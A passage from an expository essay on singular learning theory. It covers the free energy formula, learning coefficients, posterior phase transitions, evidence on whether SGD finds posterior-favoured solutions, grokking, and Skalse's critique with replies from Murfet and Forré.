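The posterior depends on the loss on a random sample, whereas this outline treats the extra loss as a fixed function. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) shows why the sampling noise has little effect. If a setting's true extra loss is K, its total extra loss over n examples differs from nK by a random amount of order √(nK). For the settings that matter, K is about 1/n, so the noise is of order 1 and belongs with the bounded terms. The proof is hardest at the perfect settings, where K is zero and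 the formula for the scaled noise becomes 0/0. Resolution of singularities provides coordinates in which the scaled noise is well defined even there and converges to a random function.

Cullen and colleagues give an exact identity that helps interpret the λ log n term. A model's free energy equals the posterior average of n × loss plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. The posterior average of n × loss exceeds its value at the best setting by only a bounded amount, so nearly all of λ log n must be divergence. This divergence is the amount of information about the parameters that the posterior adds to the prior.

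### What the formula assumes

The standard proof assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the parameter space is compact (closed and bounded), and the loss is analytic. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) also makes explicit that every parameter setting must give positive probability to every outcome that can occur, since its loss would otherwise be infinite.

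ReLU networks can violate the analyticity assumption. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found that the loss of a very small ReLU network was analytic at many, but not all, of its important solutions.

The prior must also be positive around the solution. Otherwise the exponent λ can change, as it does with Jeffreys' prior. This prior's density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information's determinant. Watanabe notes that it is zero at singularities and makes λ at least d/2. Suppose a model outputs w²x and the correct output is zero, so the extra loss is proportional to w⁴. Jeffreys' prior is then proportional to |w|. The prior volume within ε of the minimum becomes proportional to ε^(1/2) instead of ε^(1/4), and λ rises from 1/4 to 1/2, the regular value. An ordinary positive prior, such as a bell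 curve for each weight, affects only the bounded terms.

Relatively finite variance is the most restrictive condition in practice. It requires that the difference in loss between a setting and the best one have a variance across examples of at most a constant times its average. All the best settings in the region must therefore make the same predictions on the data. If two of them made different predictions with equal average loss, their total losses on a sample of n examples would differ by a random amount of order √n. At n = 10,000, that is of order 100, while log n is only 9.2.

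When a model contains the true distribution, the formula's condition is guaranteed to hold only for perfect solutions. For a simple solution with higher loss, the condition has to be verified separately. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* makes this point about its own version of the formula, and Chen and colleagues assume the condition for each region they compare. Watanabe warns that when a singular model cannot represent the true distribution, the condition generally fails and the free energy behaves differently.

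*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* partly relaxes the requirement of identically distributed data. It treats each whole episode of an agent's behaviour as one example and replaces loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. The episodes may come from many different policies, and are weighted to correct for the difference between the policy that produced each one and the policy being evaluated. The theorem requires every possible episode to have non-negative regret, which holds if the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy. The proof also treats the episodes as independent given the sequence of policies that produced them, but in real training each policy depends on what happened in earlier episodes.

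### Comparison with the classical penalty

In a regular model, λ is d/2 and m is 1, so the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, n × loss + (d/2) log n. According to *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, this differs from the model's free energy only by a random amount that stays bounded.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) derives the same penalty from the amount of information needed to send a fitted model. With n examples, rounding each parameter to a grid with spacing of about 1/√n is precise enough. Specifying a point on that grid takes about (1/2) log n units of information per parameter, or (d/2) log n for all d parameters, but a singular model can need far less.

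The ten-layer linear network from the previous section has 1,000 weights and a learning coefficient of 27.5 when the target is zero. At n = 10,000 the classical penalty is about 4,600, while λ log n is about 250. A statistician using the classical formula would conclude that the network was far too complex for the data.

Earlier researchers tried to account for flatness by adding half the logarithm of the determinant of the loss's curvature matrix to the classical penalty. Lau and colleagues point out that this term is undefined for neural networks. If the curvature is zero in even one direction, the determinant is also zero, and zero has no logarithm. The term can be repaired for the mildest kind of degeneracy, but not in general.

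Statisticians can estimate the free energy of a singular model with either of two substitutes for the classical BIC. The singular BIC keeps the maximum-likelihood fit but replaces d/2 with an estimate of λ, so it relies on theoretical results about λ for that model. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) gives an alternative that needs no such results but requires sampling from a tempered posterior.

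### The odds between two regions

Statisticians have long used free energy to choose between separate models. The same comparison works between regions of one model, and this is internal model selection. Let U be the region around a simpler solution and V the region around a more accurate one. Subtracting their free energies, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do, gives the logarithm of the odds:

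log(odds of U over V) = (LLC of V − LLC of U) × log n − n × (loss of U − loss of V) + smaller terms

Equivalently, the odds are n^(LLC gap) × exp(−n × loss gap), apart from the smaller terms, which the following examples leave out.

If the two solutions have equal loss, the exponential factor is 1 and the odds in favour of the simpler solution grow as a power of n. With an LLC gap of 2, these odds are 10⁴ to 1 at 100 examples and 10⁸ to 1 at 10,000. Even a gap of 1/2 gives 100 to 1 at 10,000 examples. The bounded terms multiply these odds by a factor that stays bounded as n grows, so the simpler solution eventually dominates even if the prior favoured the other one.

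If the simpler solution has higher loss, the posterior favors it only until the dataset is large enough for the difference in loss to outweigh the difference in complexity. For example, its LLC might be lower by 10 and its loss higher by 0.01.

| Examples | 10 × log n | 0.01 × n | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.1 | 1 | 4 × 10¹⁹ to 1 for the simpler |
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 10 | 5 × 10²⁵ to 1 for the simpler |
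| 5,000 | 85.2 | 50 | 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1 for the simpler |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | even |
| 20,000 | 99.0 | 200 | 7 × 10⁴³ to 1 for the more accurate |

The odds are even when n/log n equals the LLC gap divided by the loss gap. Here this ratio is 1,000, so the odds are even at about 9,100 examples. The simpler solution's lead grows with each new example until n itself reaches this ratio, at 1,000 examples, and then shrinks. It grows at first because log n is still rising fast enough to outweigh the difference in loss.

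The prior can change this sequence. The simpler solution's lead never exceeds about 5 × 10²⁵ to 1, so a prior that favours the accurate solution by more than that keeps it ahead throughout. A bell-curve prior with variance 1 for each weight favours the accurate solution by this factor when its sum of squared weights is 118 lower than the simpler solution's, a small difference for a network with millions of weights.

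### A test in a small network

A switch between two solutions happens at a finite n, where the formula's accuracy is hard to establish from theory alone. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the formula on a network with 18 parameters. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then outputs a reconstruction of the inputs. Its weights assign each input an arrow in a plane. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon.

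The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon, 0.048 against 0.069, but a higher LLC, 8.5 against 7. Each LLC is half the number of parameter directions that change the output. Rotating all the arrows together leaves the output unchanged, so 17 of the 18 directions count at the hexagon. At the pentagon, the ignored input's two weights and its bias can also vary without changing the output, which leaves 14.

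Chen and colleagues used these values and the prior to predict a switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 examples. They then sampled the posterior at a range of dataset sizes, using ten random datasets for each size, and classified the samples by the number of corners their arrows formed. The switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

This agreement depended on including one of the smaller terms, which accounts for the prior. The hexagon's parameters are larger, so the bell-curve prior makes it less probable. The loss and LLC alone would put the switch at about 445 examples. Below 400 examples, the classification became unreliable, and Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the agreement there. The experiment confirms the formula in one tiny model whose LLCs are known exactly, at a sample size where the constant terms still shift the predicted switch point by a third.

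### Phase transitions in the posterior

The switch is abrupt because the odds are the exponential of a difference that changes steadily with n. In the example with gaps of 10 and 0.01, each additional example near the crossing changes the log odds by only about 0.009. Yet the simpler solution's share of the two regions' combined mass falls from 99% to 1% between about 8,600 and 9,630 examples. If both gaps were ten times larger, the crossing would stay in the same place, but the fall would take only about 100 examples.

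The switch is rapid on any one dataset, but its position varies between datasets because the formula uses the loss on the actual sample. Suppose the difference in loss between the two solutions has a standard deviation of 0.1 from one example to the next. Over 9,100 examples, the total difference then varies by about 9.5 between datasets, enough to move the switch by about 1,000 examples in either direction.

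Researchers call such a switch a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. Physical transitions usually occur with a change in temperature, whereas these occur with a change in n or in β, the constant that adjusts how strongly the data influence the posterior. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in mixture models, a type of regression and small neural networks. As β increased, the posterior concentrated on settings that used fewer degrees of freedom, and near the switches it fluctuated between competing configurations. Any measurement that distinguishes the two configurations varies most when the posterior is split evenly between them, so a peak in its variance can reveal a transition. The paper describes the resemblance to physics as an analogy because β controls how concentrated the posterior is, not a physical energy.

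In this kind of phase transition, posterior mass shifts from one region to another without having to occupy the parameters in between. This doesn't describe a single network moving from one solution to another. The two solutions in the example differ in loss by only 0.01, so a phase transition doesn't necessarily change the network's abilities dramatically. Sudden changes during SGD training are a separate phenomenon, and Chen and colleagues state that they have no necessary relation to phase transitions in the posterior.

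With more than two solutions, some switches in rank have no visible effect. Suppose the example has a third solution whose LLC is 15 higher than the simplest one's and whose loss is 0.05 lower. It has more posterior mass than the simplest solution from about 2,300 examples onward. The original two still switch ranks at about 9,100, but by then both have negligible mass. Chen and colleagues call any switch in rank a local transition and a change in the top-ranked solution a global one.

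The analysis also implies diminishing returns if the constant terms are ignored. Because n/log n rises with n, each new solution the posterior favors must add more LLC per unit of loss removed than the previous one did. The posterior therefore concentrates first on solutions that remove a lot of loss for little added complexity, and reaches refinements that add more complexity for the same reduction in loss only when there is much more data.

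### Error on new data from the same source

The learning coefficient also determines how well Bayesian predictions work on new examples. To predict the next example, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. The probability this average gives to the example that actually occurs is Z after n + 1 examples divided by Z after n, so the loss on that example is the increase in free energy from n to n + 1. By the formula, this increase is on average about the loss of the best setting plus λ × (log(n + 1) − log n), and this second term is approximately λ/n.

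This calculation suggests the result but does not prove it, because the bounded terms could change by more than 1/n from one example to the next. Watanabe proved separately that if the model contains the true distribution, the expected Bayesian generalisation error is λ/n plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n. This error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the averaged prediction from the truth, which is how much the prediction's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible.

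For the ten-layer linear network, the theorem gives an error of about 0.003 at 10,000 examples, whereas dividing half the parameter count by n would give 0.05. As Levine observes, the perfect solutions that the posterior favours, those with low LLCs, are therefore also the ones for which the theorem predicts the smallest error.

This result depends on the averaging. Under suitable conditions, Watanabe derives a different error for the single setting that best fits the training data, equal to 1/(2n) times the largest squared noise fluctuation on the set of perfect settings. This can be much larger than λ/n, because a singular model has many perfect settings at which noise can distort the fit. SGD also returns a single setting, so the theorem does not directly give the error of a network trained in the ordinary way.

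The theorem also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. A network trained on independent examples to imitate good play in the coin game could learn either "move right" or "go to the coin". These rules agree on every training level, so they count as the same solution in the theorem. With enough data, the predicted error can be arbitrarily small, but it is the same whichever rule the network follows when someone moves the coin.

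## Does gradient descent find the parameters the posterior favours?

The free energy formula ranks regions of parameter space by their posterior mass, but the ranking matters for AI only if SGD tends to stop in high-ranking regions. Theory gives several reasons to expect exceptions. Experiments have found some, as well as cases where SGD and the posterior agree closely.

### How SGD differs from posterior sampling

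Each SGD step depends only on the gradient at the current parameters, so a run can move only to nearby parameters. If a ridge of high loss separates two valleys, a run that starts in the narrower valley may never reach the wider one, however much more posterior mass the wider one holds.

SGD can also get trapped without any ridge. A sampling method is ergodic if a single run, continued long enough, spends time in each region in proportion to one fixed distribution, wherever it began. *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, a talk from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, describes one way SGD fails this condition. Once two units in a layer become equivalent, every gradient step changes them in the same way, so SGD can never separate them. A layer of 100 units has 4,950 pairs that could merge like this. The posterior gives zero probability to the settings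 in which a given pair has merged, because they form a slice of parameter space with no volume, but an SGD run that enters the slice stays there.

Langevin dynamics and SGD also differ in their noise. Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, and under suitable conditions its long-run distribution is proportional to exp(−constant × loss). SGD's noise comes from the random choice of batches, so its strength and direction depend on the current parameters. If a network trained on squared error fits every example exactly, every batch has a gradient of zero and the noise disappears.

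Finally, the number of training steps is different from the sample size. The posterior stays the same on a fixed dataset, but SGD can keep changing the parameters for as long as it runs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose a correspondence between steps and examples, which is a hypothesis about SGD and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

### Global, local and tempered posteriors

"SGD behaves like the posterior" can mean several things. On the global reading, if someone trains many networks from random starts, the share that ends in each region of parameter space is close to that region's posterior mass. On the local reading, SGD visits parameter settings within the region a run has reached roughly in proportion to the posterior restricted to that region. The local reading doesn't explain why the run reached that region rather than another.

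Either reading can use a tempered posterior, which is proportional to exp(−nβ × loss) × prior for some β other than 1. For SGD, β would depend on the learning rate and the batch size. The choice of β can change which solution is favoured, because a tempered posterior ranks regions roughly as an ordinary posterior with nβ examples would. In the earlier example, two solutions have LLCs that differ by 10 and losses that differ by 0.01. With 100,000 examples, the ordinary posterior puts nearly all its mass on the more accurate one. If β is 0.05, then nβ is 5,000, and the odds are about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1 for the simpler one. The claim that SGD samples from a tempered posterior therefore doesn't predict which solution training will find unless β is also specified.

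### Counting the functions that SGD finds

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) tested the global reading by comparing functions instead of parameters. It defined a function as the list of labels a network gives to a small test set, and considered only networks with no errors on the training set. With 100 test images and two possible labels, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible functions.

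Mingard and colleagues used SGD to train between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting weights and counted how often each function appeared. They usually stopped training each network when it first classified every training example correctly. The Bayesian probability of a function is the chance of getting it by drawing weights at random from the starting distribution and keeping only draws that fit the training data. Almost no draw would fit, so they approximated this probability with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that exactly matches a randomly initialised network when its layers are infinitely wide.

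In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits using 10,000 training images. Mingard and colleagues compared a million SGD runs with a million Bayesian samples from a Gaussian process. The two sets had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each set. The probabilities of these functions under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

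The correlation also appeared for pictures of clothing, film reviews and a small set of radar measurements, for convolutional and recurrent networks, and for several variants of SGD, including Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. The correlation was weaker with 1,000 training images than with 20,000. With cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, the points lay further from equality, perhaps because the Bayesian calculation then needs a second approximation. Batch size, learning rate and choice of optimiser all shifted the frequencies slightly. Mingard and colleagues also mention that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences between SGD and the posterior in 2020, when they sampled networks of finite width instead of using a Gaussian process.

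This is the best evidence for the global reading, but it covers only part of premise 1. All the functions fit the training data perfectly, so their Bayesian ranking comes entirely from the prior, and the experiment does not test any trade-off between loss and complexity. The Gaussian process describes functions, so it cannot show whether SGD prefers the more singular of two parameter settings that compute the same function. A million runs cannot measure events much rarer than one in a million, so Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that SGD avoids functions with many errors as strongly as the posterior does.

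### A transition that SGD did not make

Chen and colleagues compared the parameters that gradient descent finds with those the posterior favours, using the 18-parameter network whose posterior switches from a pentagon to a hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. They trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. In one set of runs, they started near arrangements with four corners to take the network past several high-loss solutions. In another, they started 400 runs from parameters sampled from the posterior at 100 examples.

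SGD lingered near the same polygons on which the posterior concentrates. The loss stayed level near one polygon, then dropped suddenly and levelled off near another, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop. The free energy formula predicts the same progression from higher loss and lower LLC to lower loss and higher LLC as the dataset grows. Some estimates for the most singular solutions were negative, so only the order of the estimates is informative.

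Yet no run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. The free energy formula, with its prior term, gives the hexagon roughly 1,700 times the pentagon's posterior mass at 1,000 examples. Runs that left the pentagon went instead to a variant of it in which one bias is positive. The variant has the same LLC as the hexagon but a higher loss, 0.062. On loss and LLC alone, the variant would have more posterior mass than the pentagon only beyond about 1,600 examples, when the hexagon already dominates both. SGD therefore reached an improvement on the pentagon, but not the region with the most posterior mass. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition to the hexagon may be possible but very unlikely at any one step, for instance because the two regions are far apart or a high barrier separates them.

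They therefore proposed that whenever SGD jumps from one solution to another during training, the posterior also has a phase transition between the same two solutions at some sample size. They called this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, and its converse need not hold. The hypothesis could fail if SGD jumped to a solution with a lower LLC, because a posterior transition to lower loss should normally raise the LLC. Of the eight kinds of jump they list, their analysis supports a matching posterior transition for six and is inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis is true, it limits which jumps can occur but doesn't predict which ones will.

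### Transformers that generalise before they memorise

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked for the same trade-off in transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each training sequence contained 16 noisy examples of one linear rule, defined by eight numbers, and the network had to predict each output from the examples before it. They varied the number of different rules in the training data from one to 32,768, and also trained a network on an unlimited supply of rules.

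A network can solve this task in two ways. It can use ridge regression, which fits a linear rule while keeping the coefficients small and works for any rule. Or it can memorise the training rules and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples seen so far. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution whenever the number of training rules is finite, but does worse on new rules.

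With an intermediate number of rules, the networks' loss on new rules first fell and then rose. Carroll and colleagues recorded every network's predictions on 512 fixed sequences throughout training and extracted the two main directions in which the predictions varied. The second direction matched the difference between ridge regression and memorisation, and along it the networks moved first towards ridge regression and then towards memorisation. The two directions together accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, so most of the variation was in other directions.

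Neither a preference for accuracy alone nor one for simplicity alone would explain why ridge regression appears first and later disappears. Carroll and colleagues propose that SGD, like the posterior, trades loss against complexity at a rate that changes over time, and they report that LLC estimates support this. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a similar sequence in transformers trained on Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. In some transformers, a general solution appeared and then gradually turned into a memorising one.

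The order of events fits the Bayesian account, but other accounts predict it too. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) relates the competition between memorising and generalising to kernel regression, a simpler method that some very wide networks approximate as they train. It also cites researchers who explain the sequence as a changing mixture of the two solutions, which would not require a switch between regions of parameter space. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to predict when the change happens from separately measured losses and LLCs, as Chen and colleagues did for the posterior of their toy model.

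### Stages in a small language model

For language models, nobody knows in advance which solutions compete. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore identified stages of training before examining what the network had learned in each. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text, estimated its LLC throughout training, and divided the run wherever the LLC curve levelled off, which gave five stages.

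In the first stage, the network learned which token (word or word fragment) tends to follow which. In the second, it learned common longer phrases. During the third and fourth, it built an induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it then. Training runs with different random starts went through similar stages. The researchers also divided the training of a regression transformer with about 50,000 parameters into stages, but standard measures of curvature did not show the boundaries clearly. Stagewise learning also occurs in reinforcement learning.

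These results suggest that the geometry measured by the LLC changes when a network's internal structure does. They are weaker evidence that SGD follows the posterior, because Hoogland and colleagues did not sample the language model's posterior and present the posterior's phase transitions as an analogy that motivated their method. The LLC also falls during some of their stages. If the loss falls too, the later solution is simpler and more accurate. By the main terms of the free energy formula, the posterior would then favour that solution at every sample size, so SGD's dynamics must explain why training reaches it late.

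### Grokking on a fixed dataset

Such delays define grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, performs badly on held-out data for a long time and then suddenly improves. The dataset stays the same throughout, so the improvement cannot come from more examples changing the posterior.

Cullen and colleagues study grokking in small networks that learn to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by a prime. They separate two questions that people tend to merge when they use the phrase "phase transition". The LLC determines which of two solutions with near-zero training loss has more posterior mass, while the dynamics of optimisation determine when SGD moves between them. On this account, the network first settles in a memorising region with a higher LLC and later moves to a generalising region with a lower one. SGD could still spend most of training in the memorising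 region, however strongly the posterior favours the generalising one.

In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, LLC estimates made from the training data alone tracked the onset of generalisation and correlated with the severity of its delay across training settings. Training reached the solution that the posterior favours, but only after a delay that the posterior does not account for, so a developer who stopped early would get the solution that the posterior disfavours. The experiments do not rule out other causes of the move between solutions. Earlier work linked grokking to the size of the weights, and Cullen and colleagues' own analysis of training includes a penalty on large weights, which keeps changing a network after its training loss has almost vanished.

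### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) gives the most explicit theory of how SGD relates to the posterior when solutions are singular. It starts from the distance a network's weights travel during training. In an ordinary random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time. SGD often moves faster than this early in training and more slowly later, like water seeping through soil with few open channels.

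In their model, the low-loss parameters are the pores, and the LLC describes their volume. The spectral dimension d describes how quickly the moving parameters spread into new pores. Near a solution, the distance travelled after t steps grows as t^(d/(2λ)), where λ is the LLC. For a small, already trained story-writing model, Hennick and De Baerdemacker estimated an LLC of 32 and a spectral dimension of 21.4, which gives an exponent of 0.33. A hundred times as many steps would then take the weights about 4.6 times as far, compared with ten times for an ordinary random walk.

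The model's curves fit the measured distances very well, but this does little to confirm the role of the LLC. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate d by measuring the exponent and multiplying it by 2λ, so λ cancels when they use d to predict the distance. A more informative result is that, among networks trained on handwritten digits with large batches and low learning rates, the average LLC was strongly correlated with the total distance travelled. With Adam instead of SGD, the final LLC was not strongly related to the distance.

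The link to the posterior comes from an equation for the probability distribution of many SGD runs over parameter space. In a steady state this distribution no longer changes, because the downhill pull of the loss balances the spreading caused by noise. If the noise has the same strength D throughout a region and in every direction, the steady-state density in suitable units is

density at w ∝ exp(−loss at w / D)

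With a flat prior, this is a tempered posterior with nβ = 1/D, so weaker noise acts like more data. In the theory, D depends on the LLC, the spectral dimension and a length scale the researcher chooses. Different regions can therefore have different temperatures, and SGD's solutions are more concentrated than the posterior in regions that SGD can easily reach.

The result is local and requires large batches, a small learning rate, a late stage of training and an LLC that is roughly constant across the region. It also requires a steady state, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker qualify in their abstract with "if it exists". They show that no steady state exists if the weights keep drifting steadily in an unbounded space, even slowly. The theory does not cover Adam, which developers often use to train language models.

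The assumption that a single number D can describe the noise is also less well supported than it looks. The proof makes the error small by shrinking the learning rate or enlarging the batch, but this shrinks the noise in the same proportion, so the noise could still be much stronger in some directions than in others.

To test the steady-state result, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 copies of a small network from different random starts to separate two crescents of points. They clustered the solutions and compared each cluster's share of the SGD runs with its share of the posterior, sampled by SGLD. The raw shares differed, but after correction for temperature they nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. However, the researchers had chosen the length scale by checking which values made the theory fit the SGD results, and they had started the posterior sampler from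 the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and LLC. The test therefore shows that the two distributions can match among regions SGD had already found, but it could not have detected a region with a large posterior mass that SGD always misses.

### What could draw SGD to singular points

A steady state describes where runs end up, but it does not explain what would pull a run towards a singularity. A commenter raised this objection in 2023 in response to Ege Erdil's post *My impression of singular learning theory*. The post treats SGD as Langevin dynamics, so the probability of each parameter setting depends on its loss, and functions that many settings implement are the most likely outcome. The commenter replied that researchers had known since the 1990s that networks favour such functions. In the commenter's view, singular learning theory adds a preference for the special points where valleys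 of good settings cross, but the commenter saw no mechanism that would draw SGD to those points. Erdil accepted that such points dominate in equilibrium but doubted that this matters, because he could not derive any new prediction about neural networks from it.

In the two-weight network w₁·w₂·x, the perfect settings form a cross, and the posterior concentrates at its centre as n grows. Plain gradient descent does not move along the arms towards the centre, because every point on the cross has the same loss and a gradient of zero.

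Noise changes this. Suppose the network is on the arm where w₂ = 0, with w₁ = 1, and a random batch pushes w₂ to 0.1. The loss w₁²w₂² then has a slope of 0.2 in w₂, which pushes w₂ back to the arm, and a slope of 0.02 in w₁, which pushes w₁ towards zero. Each excursion therefore ends slightly nearer the centre. Corlouer (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, observed this zigzag in simulations of a two-dimensional landscape where a valley leads to a more singular point. SGD converged to that point, as the posterior does, but slowed down on the way.

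The mechanism depends on noise across the valley. Corlouer also simulated a valley where the loss at the floor has no curvature in any direction. SGD stopped where it first met the valley and got no closer to the most singular point, although no barrier blocked it. The posterior concentrated at that point. For models that are linear in their inputs, Corlouer shows that near a solution the strength of SGD's noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature of the loss, so to a first approximation there is no noise in directions without curvature.

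In one dimension, with a large enough learning rate, SGD crossed a barrier from a sharp minimum to a flatter one. When both minima had zero curvature, it never left the less singular one during the simulation. SGD therefore stays for a long time at degenerate points in general, including those the posterior doesn't favour. These landscapes have only one or two parameters, and a real network has many more directions in which noise could move SGD away from such a point.

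Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives the attraction a more general mathematical form. He considers gradient descent with small, equal noise in every direction, starting from a setting with zero loss. On an arm of the cross, the noise jitters the parameters around the arm, and on average this pulls them towards the centre with a strength proportional to 1/(distance from the centre). In the limit, the parameters reach the centre and stay there. On a cross whose arms have LLCs of 1/2 and 1/4, parameters that start on the first arm eventually reach the second and never return. For analytic losses in general, Larsson derives a candidate limit in which the parameters pass through increasingly singular points, up to the most singular ones they can reach without leaving the set of zero-loss settings.

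This answers the commenter's objection for Langevin dynamics if the process converges to the candidate limit, which Larsson leaves unproved. It does not yet answer the objection for SGD, whose noise varies with direction. Langevin dynamics and SGD behave differently if the loss is w₁⁴w₂⁴, as it is when both weights enter the network squared. Langevin noise, which is equal in every direction, would still pull the parameters to the centre of the cross, but SGD's noise vanishes everywhere on the arms, so a run that reaches an arm stays at the point it reached.

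### The form of the premise that survives

The global reading is false as a general claim. SGD can remain at a solution with a tiny fraction of another's posterior mass because a barrier blocks it, there is too little noise, or it runs for too few steps. But for small, wide networks that fit their data perfectly, the global reading is a good approximation to how often SGD finds common functions, and any adequate theory of SGD has to explain why.

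The most defensible version of premise 1 is that plain SGD tends to move towards regions of higher posterior mass among those it can reach, where the posterior is taken at an effective sample size that depends partly on the training settings. Theory supports this under restrictive conditions, and the order in which small transformers learn is consistent with it. It remains a conjecture for large networks and for Adam. Researchers can also reconcile almost any result with it unless they fix the temperature and the set of reachable regions before looking at the outcome. Experiments that retrain networks on altered data are a stricter test, because researchers must use the posterior to predict the effect of the change in advance.

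A developer trying to control what a network learns has some reason to expect a solution with a large posterior mass, provided that training can reach it, but a small posterior mass is a poor reason to rule a solution out. If the network could pass through an undesirable solution early in training, the developer would also need to know how long SGD is likely to stay there, and the posterior contains no information about that. That time depends on the starting weights, the learning rate, the batch size and when training stops, all of which developers can adjust without changing the data.

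## Does the learning coefficient explain simplicity and generalisation?

Premise 2 looked the most secure of the four because it rests on Watanabe's theorems. Many accounts also conclude from these theorems that neural networks learn simple functions and therefore do well on examples they have not seen. In its summary of the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, the research organisation FAR.AI writes that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize through degeneracy in loss landscapes", where degeneracy means that the parameters can change without changing the loss. This conclusion holds only if a low learning coefficient λ goes with a simple function and real training sets are large enough for the theorems to apply. Critics have challenged both conditions.

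### Skalse's polynomial

A network with 500,000 weights can fit 50,000 images of handwritten digits in many ways, most of which would misclassify new images, yet training usually finds a function that classifies new images well. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the explanation must lie in the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In a Bayesian learner, this bias comes from the prior and from the parameter-function map, the architecture's rule for turning weights into a function. Because Watanabe's theorems hold for nearly any prior and any analytic map, including maps that make very poor learners, Skalse concludes that the theory abstracts away from what produces generalisation.

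His example is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the single data point x = 1, y = 1. Most people would guess the constant. Skalse argues that the learning coefficient λ is lowest at x⁴, because more directions in parameter space leave that function unchanged, and that the learner in this example therefore favours the most complicated of the five.

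The volume law gives a different result. With only that data point, the extra loss is the square of the sum of the five coefficients minus one. Changing θ₁ always changes the sum, so λ is 1/2 at every solution. To get a separate λ for each of the five functions, suppose the inputs are spread over an interval and each function is the correct one in turn. The extra loss then behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one per coefficient. No parameter appears in two coefficients, so their contributions to λ add. A coefficient that should equal 1 contributes 1/2. A coefficient that should equal 0 also contributes 1/2, because its loss has a form such as (θ₂θ₃)². So λ is 5/2 for all five functions, and only the multiplicity m differs.

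| Correct function | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 |
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 |

The model does give x⁴ more room than the constant, but only by a factor that is a power of a logarithm. Murfet, replying under the post, was unsure which function had the lower λ and did not think the argument depended on it, because it would be easy to build a model that illustrates Skalse's point. One such model is f(x) = a² + bx². If the correct function is the constant 1, each weight contributes 1/2 and λ is 1. If the correct function is x², then a must be zero and the loss rises with a⁴, so a contributes only 1/4. b still contributes 1/2, which makes λ 3/4, so x² counts as simpler than the constant in this model.

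### What the theory has explained so far

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ does depend on the map from parameters to predicted distributions, as well as on the data distribution and the prior. If λ favours odd functions in Skalse's example, that is because the map is odd. Forré also pointed to the λ/n theorem as a result about generalisation, although it concerns Bayesian prediction as the amount of data grows, which is not what most deep learning researchers measure.

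Forré is right about the definition, so Skalse's claim that the theory ignores the map is wrong as stated. But a formula that contains the map explains nothing about neural networks until someone evaluates it for those networks. Murfet conceded this when he separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, when classical formulas penalise every parameter. He thinks the theory comes close to answering it. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. He wrote that the theory gives no deep reason for this, and Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better.

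Murfet still thinks the theory makes the second puzzle smaller. For a single draw from the posterior, Watanabe's results give an expected loss on new examples of about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

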